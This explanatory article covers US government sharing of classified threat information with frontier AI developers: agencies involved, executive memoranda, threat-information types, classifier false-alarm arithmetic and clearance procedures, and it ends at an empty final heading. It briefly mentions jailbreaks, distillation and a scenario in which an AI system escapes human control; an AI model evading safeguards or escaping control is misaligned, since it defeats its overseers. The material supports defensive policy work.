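# Government sharing of classified threat information with AI companies

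## Background: secrets, agencies and AI developers

Some national security agencies share classified information about weapons, hackers and hostile states with the companies that train advanced AI models, to help them keep their models from assisting an attack. The practice is new and centres on the United States, where most of the leading developers work.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide what their models refuse. Their staff train the models to decline certain requests and run safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. The difficulty is that most of these staff have never seen a classified file on a foreign weapons programme, while the officials who read such files do not build the models.

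Suppose an AI developer is deciding which chemistry questions its model will refuse. Blocking too many would make the model useless to drug researchers, but blocking too few may let it help with the one step where would-be weapon makers usually fail. An intelligence analyst who has spent years watching a foreign programme may know which step that is, but the identity of the step is itself secret, and telling the developer would mean more people know it. Hersman (2026) warned in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that an understanding of how hostile actors pursue dangerous AI capabilities would "remain locked behind highly classified walls".

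Agencies also have gaps in what they know about AI models. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. An agency can therefore know exactly which step matters to a weapon maker but not whether this year's models can help with it. To find out, the agency has to either share part of the secret with the company or get access to the model and test it.

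### Terms

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its disclosure would damage national security. One example is the name of an informant inside a foreign missile programme. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage officials expect from a leak.

To receive a secret, a person normally needs a clearance, which is an official finding that they can be trusted with classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person receives a particular secret only if their work requires it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for submarine sonar, for example, isn't entitled to see a report on another country's biological weapons. An AI company with cleared staff therefore still has to persuade an agency that they need the secret to decide what a model refuses.

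CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes the weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and a deliberately spread disease is a biological one. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a criminal has it write code to hack a bank. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines one case of misuse, in which a user gets past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon, and two other emergencies: a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and a system escapes human control. Secret threat information is most relevant to the misuse and the theft, because both involve a human adversary whom an intelligence agency can watch.

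Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a page from a public textbook, but may give a great deal by finding the mistake in a stalled experiment. The amount also depends on who is asking, since a novice and a state laboratory need help with different problems. Test scores measure uplift poorly. Hersman cites a benchmark on which models from 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but adds that it measures knowledge and not weaponisation. Estimating uplift from a score requires knowing what real weapon makers lack, and the best evidence on that is often secret.

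### Who knows what

The knowledge lies scattered across government.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign electronic communications. It knows how foreign hackers work and which systems they are after.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, knows how to design and build them. It also leads the government's testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, a role that the Department of Energy described in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*.
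- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the other foreign intelligence agencies follow other countries' weapons programmes. AI itself is now among their targets: the administration's AI Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, calls for them to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) see attacks at home. The FBI investigates terrorism, spying and computer crime, while CISA helps to defend civilian government networks and services such as hospitals and water supply.
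- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. What it knows best is how models behave, and for knowledge of adversaries it depends on other agencies.
- The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Microsoft has signed testing agreements with both bodies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

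CAISI is the companies' usual point of contact with the rest of the US government, and it is small. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it their unreleased models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for such testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

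No single agency has the expertise on chemical and biological weapons that NNSA has on nuclear weapons. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a 2024 division of labour that assigned cyber threats to the NSA, nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department, and chemical and biological threats to the Department of Homeland Security "in coordination with other relevant agencies". A company with a question about a pathogen may therefore need answers from several departments, each of which holds its own classified information.

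### Chronology

Five events between 2024 and 2026 set the present arrangements.

- On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, in which he told agencies to build the means of testing frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks.
- In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, called for CAISI to work with frontier developers on evaluating the national security risks of their models.
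- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), under which it gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans.
- On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register (2026) carries as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and so set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access.
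- On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he also directed agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies.

### What NSM-25 asked for

Biden's memorandum contains the fullest public plan for using classified information to test AI models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was to be the companies' main point of contact and to lead the unclassified tests. Agencies that held classified information were to run classified tests alongside these. Developers could choose whether to take part.

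| Risk | Who had to act | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Become able to run fast classified tests of whether a misused model could speed up hacking operations | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to become able to run fast tests, classified and unclassified | 120 days |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap for future classified tests | 210 days |
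| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Start a pilot project with the experts and facilities for classified tests | 270 days |
| Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous behaviour | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days |

The nuclear task was the most detailed. NNSA's tests were to draw on classified threat information and on Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Biden asked for automated tests that NNSA would keep up to date, and for an interface through which human experts could try to get dangerous answers from a model. He also asked for the legal and technical means to move a company's model into government facilities quickly and securely. The department had 30 days after receiving a model to complete a first evaluation.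 It was to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable.

Biden asked for less on chemical and biological weapons, and set later deadlines. The agencies had to give him a roadmap first, with any classified tests due later. In preparing the roadmap they had to consider, among other things, how to keep outsiders from mistaking such tests for the development of offensive weapons. Homeland Security was to supply "threat and risk information", help interpret the results and advise other agencies on remedies.

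In all of these tests, the classified information stays with the agency and the model is brought there. Biden told the AI Safety Institute to give developers feedback on the risks its own tests revealed, and to be the government's main channel to them when any agency found a model that could significantly harm public safety. He did not, in these testing provisions, tell any agency to give a developer the classified knowledge behind a test. A company could learn that its model had a problem with nuclear questions without learning which facts made the answers dangerous.

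The memorandum is good evidence of what the White House wanted but much weaker evidence of what agencies built. The shortest testing deadline expired in February 2025, a month after Biden left office, so the work fell to an administration that had already revoked his main executive order on AI. NSM-25 remained in effect until June 2026. The White House's fact sheet on its replacement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

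Commentators disagree about how much the replacement changed, even within a single publication. Nguyen writes that Biden ran frontier testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen overstates the difference on testing, because Biden had already assigned classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department, and CAISI kept signing agreements with developers under Trump.

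The new documents omit the earlier detailed public mandate to test AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Executive Order 14409 provides only for tests of cyber capabilities. The public text of NSPM-11 asks for standard methods of testing AI for national security, but it contains no instruction to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk. Agencies can continue CBRN testing under their other powers, so these omissions don't prove that it has stopped. NSPM-11 also mentions "sharing threat intelligence" with companies, as one possible part of partnerships to protect their technology from adversaries. This would help companies prevent theft and copying, but would only indirectly help them decide what a model should refuse.

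### What the public can see

Part of the policy is secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days, so it was due in early September 2026. Either annex could contain instructions on sharing that would change the description above.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA had taken a leading part in the new voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies had joined. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described safety measures that the White House and the companies were working out in secret. Even a developer may not learn how its own model performed, because under Executive Order 14409 officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

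Rules, announcements and disputes are therefore much easier to document than the information exchanged. Hersman could date the government's move to force Anthropic to withdraw two models (12 June 2026) and the models' return (30 June) because both sides acted publicly. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about Claude Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities. This shows that the two sides talked and that Anthropic had information to share, but not whether any official shared secret information in return.

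## What threat information is and what a developer can do with it

Threat information is knowledge of who may do harm, what they seek, how they work and which technical steps matter to them. Network defenders have exchanged it for years. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) defines it broadly, as anything about a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker's activities. The guide is for people whose job is to keep intruders out. An AI developer also has to decide what its model will tell its customers, and dividing threat information into four kinds helps with that decision.

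### Four kinds

Information about actors covers who is trying to do harm and what resources they have. An agency may know that one group has money and a rented laboratory but no trained chemist, while a state programme has hundreds of chemists but lacks one material it needs. Uplift depends on who is using the model, so a model that adds nothing to the state programme's work could still get the untrained group past a problem that would have stopped it. A developer therefore needs such facts to decide which actors its testers should imitate.

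Threat information can include technical bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attempts. Suppose, for example, that most forgers can print a convincing banknote but nearly all of them fail on the paper. Police who knew this would watch sales of special paper and ignore the far larger trade in ink. Similarly, a developer that knows the bottleneck for a weapon can refuse help with that step and still help students with the rest of the subject.

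Indicators are observable signs that an attack is under way or close. Johnson and colleagues give as examples the internet address of a server that attackers use and the subject line of a malicious email. For an AI developer, the useful indicators are accounts, network addresses, phrases and patterns of requests, such as forty new accounts that ask the same twenty questions in the same order. Indicators are the easiest kind of threat information to use, because a program can match them automatically. They also go out of date fastest, since an attacker can open a new account in minutes. A pattern of requests will usually stay useful longer than a list of accounts, because habits are harder to change than addresses.

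Assessments of a model cover what it can do, such as whether it can break into a certain type of network without human help, but not who might use it. A developer can make many of these assessments itself, but it can't run a classified benchmark, a set of test tasks whose content, scoring or pass mark is secret. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to prepare for the tests under Executive Order 14409 and to consider whether release dates should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

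*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Knowing about threat actors and bottlenecks improves an estimate of risk, but the paper notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to span a very broad range and give no clear threshold.

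### Threats through a model and threats to a model

A threat through a model is misuse that harms a third party, while a threat to a model is an attack on the model itself, usually to steal or copy it. A thief may take the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and then run the model without the developer's safeguards. A competitor may instead copy the model through distillation, which involves sending it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers.

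Distillation can be hard to spot from inside one company. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could match. Someone has to link the accounts to detect the campaign, and an agency that watches the people behind them may be able to link them sooner than the company can.

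Officials often use "threat intelligence" to mean information about threats to a model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts that in April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on copying by foreign entities based mainly in China, and that it committed the administration to sharing information. Defense One (2026) reported that this information concerns attempts at large-scale distillation. In NSPM-11, another White House memorandum, the sharing of threat intelligence also serves to protect companies' technology. NSPM-11 uses the phrase once more, among the reasons an agency may give for keeping a contract it would otherwise have to end, but there Trump did not specify the type of threat.

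Industry uses the word similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, runs an agreement under which its members exchange safety information. In its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), "threats" means attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Dangerous abilities, including those relevant to CBRN weapons, go under a separate heading, "capabilities of concern".

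Some calls for more sharing also concern threats to a model. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. She was discussing whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep foreign governments from stealing their weights. The Financial Times report put both companies at or below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

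CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that agencies share cyber threat intelligence to protect weights. It separately recommends that CAISI and the national laboratories use classified datasets to find out what models can do in chemistry and biology. Within a company, security engineers can load a list of hostile addresses into tools they already have, while the staff who write test questions and train safeguard classifiers need to know what a dangerous conversation looks like. Hersman points out that organisations for sharing cyber information already exist, at least for unclassified material, but that government and industry have no established equivalent for biological risks.

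The two types of threat sometimes overlap. Stolen weights come without safeguards, so a theft can lead directly to misuse. Michael Kratsios, who signed the April memorandum, said the copiers use jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model ignores its safeguards. A report on those jailbreaks would also help the people who work to prevent misuse.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards

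A vulnerability report describes a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone is trying to, so that the recipient can fix it. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists "vulnerability coordination" among the aims of Executive Order 14409, so the order partly calls for sharing information about software flaws. Threat information helps a developer decide which flaws to fix first. For example, a team with 300 known flaws could start with the three that a hostile intelligence service is already using.

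The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing by timing and direction. An incident report follows an event that meets set criteria. It normally goes only from company to authority, and is often required by law. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, ideally before anything goes wrong. An incident can still become a source of threat information once an analyst works out who was behind it and how they operated. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses that fall short of a reportable incident, since they may contain the earliest warnings.

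An information hazard is true information that is dangerous to spread. Threat information, vulnerability reports and incident reports can all be information hazards. Knowledge of a bottleneck nearly always is one, because attackers can use it to direct their efforts, just as defenders can use it to decide what to watch.

Secrecy and hazard only partly overlap. An informant's name is secret but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, while a published scientific paper can be hazardous even though anyone may lawfully read it. If a developer's model combines several public facts into something that worries its staff, they can't safely ask outsiders whether the combination is dangerous, because asking spreads it. Hersman says companies should be able to send such questions, among other things, to a joint centre with government, which would also assess the hazards of releasing data that has both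 peaceful and military uses.

### Which safeguard each kind can change

| Safeguard | What it does | Most useful threat information |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Fixes the level of danger at which a developer adds protection or stops | Knowledge of actors and bottlenecks |
| Test questions | Measure whether a model has reached a threshold | Knowledge of bottlenecks |
| Safeguard classifier | Flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers | Knowledge of bottlenecks; phrases and patterns of requests |
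| Account ban | Removes a user | Account and address indicators; knowledge of actors |
| Staged access | Gives a model to selected users before others | Assessments of the model; knowledge of actors |

Sixteen companies agreed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues advise them to compare each risk with a base case, meaning the situation without the model. For an ordinary user, the base case is easy to construct because it consists of textbooks and a search engine. For a hostile programme, it is whatever the programme already has, which intelligence agencies try to find out. A developer without this knowledge can leave a wide margin of safety, as Raman and colleagues also recommend, but honest users then have more requests refused and wait longer for new models.

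A developer that knows which step is the bottleneck can write better test questions by focusing on that step. A broad chemistry test can overstate or understate a model's ability there. But the focused questions reveal the bottleneck, so anyone who holds the test has to guard it as carefully as the original secret.

Developers need many examples of both harmless and dangerous requests to train a safeguard classifier. The Frontier Model Forum allows its members to use shared information to create artificial examples that close known gaps. An engineer who understands a bottleneck can write hundreds of varied examples, while one who has only a list of phrases will probably produce a classifier that recognises little beyond those phrases.

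Bans require the least explanation, but their benefit is also the shortest-lived. A developer needs only an address to close an account, as developers have done after hackers misused their models, but the user then learns that someone has noticed. The adversary then tends to change its timing, target or method to get round the defence, which Johnson and colleagues call "threat shifting".

Staged access depends mostly on knowing what a model can do, and a developer's own assessment may be enough for that, as with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Information about threat actors would then help the developer decide whom to give access. A government might know, for example, that a plausible applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

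Public evidence that threat information improves these safeguards comes mainly from exchange among companies. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that these supported work on the safety and security of their models. This is the Forum's account of its own programme, and it does not measure the benefit. In May 2026 the Forum was still aiming to explore sharing with governments. Hersman claims that government intelligence would help companies calibrate safety measures and design classifiers. This is plausible for the reasons above, but she offers it as a proposal and cites no case in which classified information improved a particular safeguard.

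### A question that only a specialist finds alarming

In the invented forgery example, a user asks a model how to stop damp cotton sheets from curling as they dry. An engineer at the AI company reads this as a question about papermaking, but a specialist at the mint recognises the problem that makes forgers give up, often without understanding why they failed. If she tells the engineer why the question alarms her, she also reveals the secret that curling sheets defeat forgers.

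Under the definitions, the wording of the question is an indicator and the reason for the alarm is knowledge of a bottleneck, but here the specialist can't share the first without revealing part of the second. Anyone who reads an instruction to flag questions about curling sheets can infer that curling matters.

Suppose she still shares the instruction but nothing else. The engineer can match its wording and close variants. He won't recognise the same problem when a user asks about drying temperatures, and he can't judge whether a watercolour painter's request is innocent. He also won't notice that the instruction has become useless once the forgers switch to plastic notes. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to check three things before acting on threat information: that it is correct, that the threat is relevant, and that they understand the risks of acting and of not acting. The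 engineer can't check any of these without knowing the reason for the instruction.

The safeguard may also leak the secret to users. If the model answers every question about paper except those about curling, a forger who asks enough questions can find the gap and conclude that the mint is hiding something there. The company could refuse all questions about paper, which would hide which ones are sensitive but also turn away honest papermakers. It could instead let the model answer and silently flag the conversation for a human reviewer, which would conceal the rule but give the forger the answer.

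CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal sources or methods, and suggests that agencies can still pass on good security practice. This works for threats to a model, since a company can secure its systems well without knowing who might attack them. It helps much less with misuse, because general good practice would not lead the engineer to the question about curling. An agency can try to write a list of warning signs that is useful without revealing too much, as NNSA did for nuclear questions put to Anthropic's models. Otherwise it has to share the secret with the engineer or test the model itself.

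### A worked example of false alarms

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100 million conversations with a model are dangerous. The developer's filter flags 95% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the rest, which produces 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes more than 8,300 hours, and only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is dangerous.

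Now an agency supplies a second signal, based on threat information and independent of the filter. The developer applies this signal to the flagged conversations and keeps 80% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Filter and second signal | 76 | about 100 | about 43% |

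The reviewers' work falls to about 15 hours. The gain is so large because each test multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is dangerous. Before either test, those odds are about 1 to 1,000,000. The filter is 950 times as likely to flag a dangerous conversation as a harmless one (95% against 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 950. The second signal multiplies them by 800 (80% against 0.1%). Together they multiply the odds by 760,000, which brings them to 0.76 to 1, the 43% probability in the table.

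The multiplication is valid only if the filter and the second signal are independent. Among harmless conversations, those that set off the filter must be no more likely than the rest to set off the signal, and the same must be true among dangerous conversations. Suppose the developer trained the filter on suspicious phrases and the agency's signal is another list of phrases. A chemistry teacher who sets off the filter will then often set off the signal too. If half of the false alarms also set off the signal, 50,000 remain alongside the 76 true ones, and only about one alarm in 660 is true. An address that an agency has linked to a buyer of weapon materials is a better second signal, because a teacher's vocabulary does not affect it.

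Reports can also seem independent when they aren't. For example, a company might report a suspicious account to an agency, which months later circulates a list of suspicious accounts without naming its sources. The company finds the account on the list and takes this as confirmation, even though the listing came from its own report. Johnson and colleagues warn that recipients who can't identify the original source of a report may be unable to confirm that it came from several independent sources. This problem is especially likely with secret intelligence, because agencies often have to hide where it came from.

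The quality of the signal matters as much, and its false-alarm rate matters more than its catch rate. If the signal kept 1% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 1,000 would remain and the share of true alarms would drop from 43% to 7%. If it instead kept half as many true alarms, the share would drop only to about 28%, but the developer would miss many more dangerous conversations. Even the good signal discards 19 of the 95 true alarms, and the filter had already missed five. Those 24 may include the most dangerous users, since people who disguise their questions probably disguise their accounts as well. A sensible developer would use the signal to decide which alarms to read first and keep the others for later checks.

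In practice, nobody knows the number of dangerous conversations, which the example sets at 100. If it were one, the same two tests would leave about 100 false alarms and probably the one dangerous conversation, so under 1% of alarms would be true. If it were 1,000, about 88% would be true. Knowledge of actors helps narrow this range, because an agency may know whether a handful of people or several hundred are trying. That knowledge also affects what a developer can fairly do with an alarm. Hersman describes cyber attacks as common and demonstrable biological cases as rare, so a signal good enough to justify a ban for hacking might justify only a human review in biology. In the example, where 43% of alarms are true, automatic bans would cut off about 100 harmless conversations to stop 76 dangerous ones.

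## How classified information can lawfully reach a company

Suppose the secret about curling sheets belongs to a US intelligence agency that wants to explain it to the engineer. The agency has to authorize the disclosure, the government has to clear both the engineer and his employer, and he needs an approved place to read the information. A company that starts with none of these could easily wait eight months, and even then the engineer may be unable to use what he learns.

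### The agency's decision

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets the main US rules on classified information. The order still governed classification in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an announcement by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system.

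An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it concerns one of eight listed subjects, and if the official can describe the damage a leak would cause. The subjects include intelligence sources, weaknesses in important systems and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Information that an AI company discovers by itself normally falls outside the order, because the government doesn't control it, although nuclear weapons information comes under a stricter law. Officials may also classify a collection of facts that are each unclassified, if together they reveal a connection that needs protection. For this reason, an agency's list of 50 questions could be classified even if every question comes from a public textbook.

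The agency that first classified a piece of information, called the originator, can control who else receives it. Another agency that receives the information may normally share it within government or with an eligible American organisation outside government, provided the recipient meets the conditions for access. The originator can prevent this by marking the document to require its permission for further sharing. If CAISI received a report with this marking from an intelligence agency, it would need that agency's permission before sharing any of the contents with a developer. The originator can also declassify the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*.

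### The engineer

A company engineer needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. The standard agreement is the SF 312. Under the official booklet on the form, which The Black Vault has published, anyone who holds classified information must check the identity, clearance and need to know of each person they share it with. The person sharing it therefore can't rely on the company's word that the engineer is the right recipient.

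To get a clearance, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check his answers. They may look into his finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and interview neighbours and friends, according to a former intelligence official writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. An AI researcher with colleagues in several countries will have many foreign contacts to list. Officials then weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

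### The company

An AI company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, under the industrial security rules in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). The sponsor must have a contract or agreement in view that requires the company to have access to classified information. Since an agreement is enough, a developer could perhaps qualify through a testing partnership without selling the government anything. It would still need an official willing to argue that it needs the information, and it may not know enough about that information to make the case itself.

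The company must exist under US law and be located on US territory. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. Under the eCFR, the senior manager's duties include making decisions "based on classified threat reporting". This implies that executives of cleared companies are expected to receive some classified warnings, but the duty is part of protecting the classified information the company holds and has little to do with the information a product might give its users.

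Officials also check for foreign ownership, control or influence, which could matter to a developer that has raised money from foreign investors. They may still clear a company if it accepts limits on the foreign owner's power. According to ISOO, some of these companies also need the consent of the agency in charge of the information before they can access Restricted Data, communications-security information or compartmented intelligence (reports that only people on a special access list may read).

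Officials may grant an interim facility clearance while they complete their investigations, or a limited one for a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance. For a limited clearance, the sponsoring agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. This type looks well suited to briefing an AI developer on one threat, but it covers only the sponsoring agency's own classified information, so a developer that needed briefings from three agencies might need three limited clearances. The rules also make an exception for Homeland Security's classified critical infrastructure protection program, listed in the eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*. That exception might help if officials treated AI developers as critical infrastructure.

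### The room and the computer

A facility clearance doesn't entitle a company to store classified documents. That requires separate approval, and without it the company's engineers have to read the documents on someone else's premises. They can't photograph the documents or type notes into their work laptops, because agencies must keep classified information on systems that unauthorised people can't access.

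One locked room and one approved computer are enough for reading a classified report. Training a safeguard classifier on secret examples takes far more computing power, and few places have both that much power and approval to handle classified data. In NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, Trump gave officials 90 days to plan national security agencies' access to advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities. The plan depends on funding from Congress and does not guarantee companies any access.

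### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reported after the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 that DCSA had given an industry committee the following averages for company employees seeking a first clearance.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
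| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes up more than half the time needed to get a clearance. At the average processing time, an engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, would have received it in early December. By then the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and agreed to their return.

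Other official figures are lower, mostly because they cover different sets of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret two quarters earlier, but those figures left out the slowest 10% of cases, so comparing the two sets doesn't show that waits grew by 16 and 41 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the officials who oversee vetting reform, gives 60 days for the investigation stage of Top Secret and similar cases, compared with 97 in the table. It also omits the slowest 10%, and it covers government employees as well as contractors.

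The data also have errors. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found inaccurate or incomplete clearance statistics in 2024, some of them affected by a DCSA calculation error. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had changed its government-wide figure for one quarter's Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision. A company employee can reasonably expect a clearance to take six to eight months, but a more precise forecast would be hard to defend.

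The average wait for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to the GAO. Investigations have become faster since 2024, but the council reports that the number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter. Agencies that might share the information also have prospective hires awaiting clearance. DiMolfetta (2026) describes one case in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

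Much less is public about how long facility clearances take. DCSA aims to finish 90% of its vetting for facility clearances and foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a complete application, and the rest within 30. These are targets, not measured waits, and they exclude the time a company spends finding a sponsor and preparing the application.

### Shorter routes

An agency that can't wait for the full process has several ways round it, each with its own cost.

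| Route | Detail that reaches the company | Speed | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time read-on | All of one secret | Fast, because it needs no standing clearance | A few named people |
| Tear line | The conclusion, usually without the source and often without the reason | As fast as the agency can rewrite the report | Many, or everyone if the text is unclassified |
| Timed downgrading | All of it, eventually | Anything from weeks to decades | More at each date |
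| Seconded official | Whatever the official may tell colleagues | Fast once the official is in place | One full reader |

A one-time read-on permits a person to receive one specified secret. Hersman expects the number of cleared company staff to stay small, and proposes a core of cleared experts with read-ons for others when necessary. Agency heads have long had some freedom to decide who gets access. An older version of the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let them give access to individuals they chose under Executive Order 13526, outside the scheme for contractors. With a read-on, the engineer would hear the full explanation about curling sheets. Six months later, after the forgers had changed their methods and the company had changed its model, he would need another read-on to learn whether the explanation still held.

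A tear line is the part of a report that the agency has rewritten to hide sources and methods. The 2009 executive order on classified information encourages this by requiring officials, whenever practicable, to either put the secret part in a separate addendum or write a version at the lowest possible classification. For example, an agency can protect an informant by rewriting "our informant in the workshop saw the sheets curl" as "forgers have trouble with damp sheets". If the trouble with damp sheets is itself secret, the agency has to write something vaguer, such as "forgers have trouble with paper", which the recipient could have guessed. Tear lines therefore work better for sharing hostile network addresses than for sharing an adversary's technical bottlenecks.

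In timed downgrading, the agency sets a date when a secret drops to a lower level or becomes unclassified. Under the order, officials must set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. If they can't choose an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An agency could release a list of hostile accounts after three weeks with little loss, because the attackers will have abandoned most of them. A bottleneck that has stopped weapon makers for 30 years may stop them for another 30, so a sensible official would set the latest date available for information about it.

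A cleared reader who thinks that information no longer needs protection may challenge its classification, but appeals are too backlogged for a developer to plan a release around the outcome. The appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines.

Under a secondment, an official who already knows the classified information can work at the company for a year, sit in on its planning and notice when a proposed test would not test what matters. Hersman also suggests that company experts serve in government for a time. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered work to begin by early October 2026 on a reserve of AI specialists from outside government whom agencies could call on for national security problems. These specialists could help an agency understand a model, but they too would have to keep classified information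 from their employers when they returned.

In an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible to receive it. The agency must disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible, and promptly inform the originator. The information remains classified afterwards. This exception would cover an attack in progress that a developer could help to stop, but it would be hard to apply to a routine decision about which questions a model should refuse.

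### The last step

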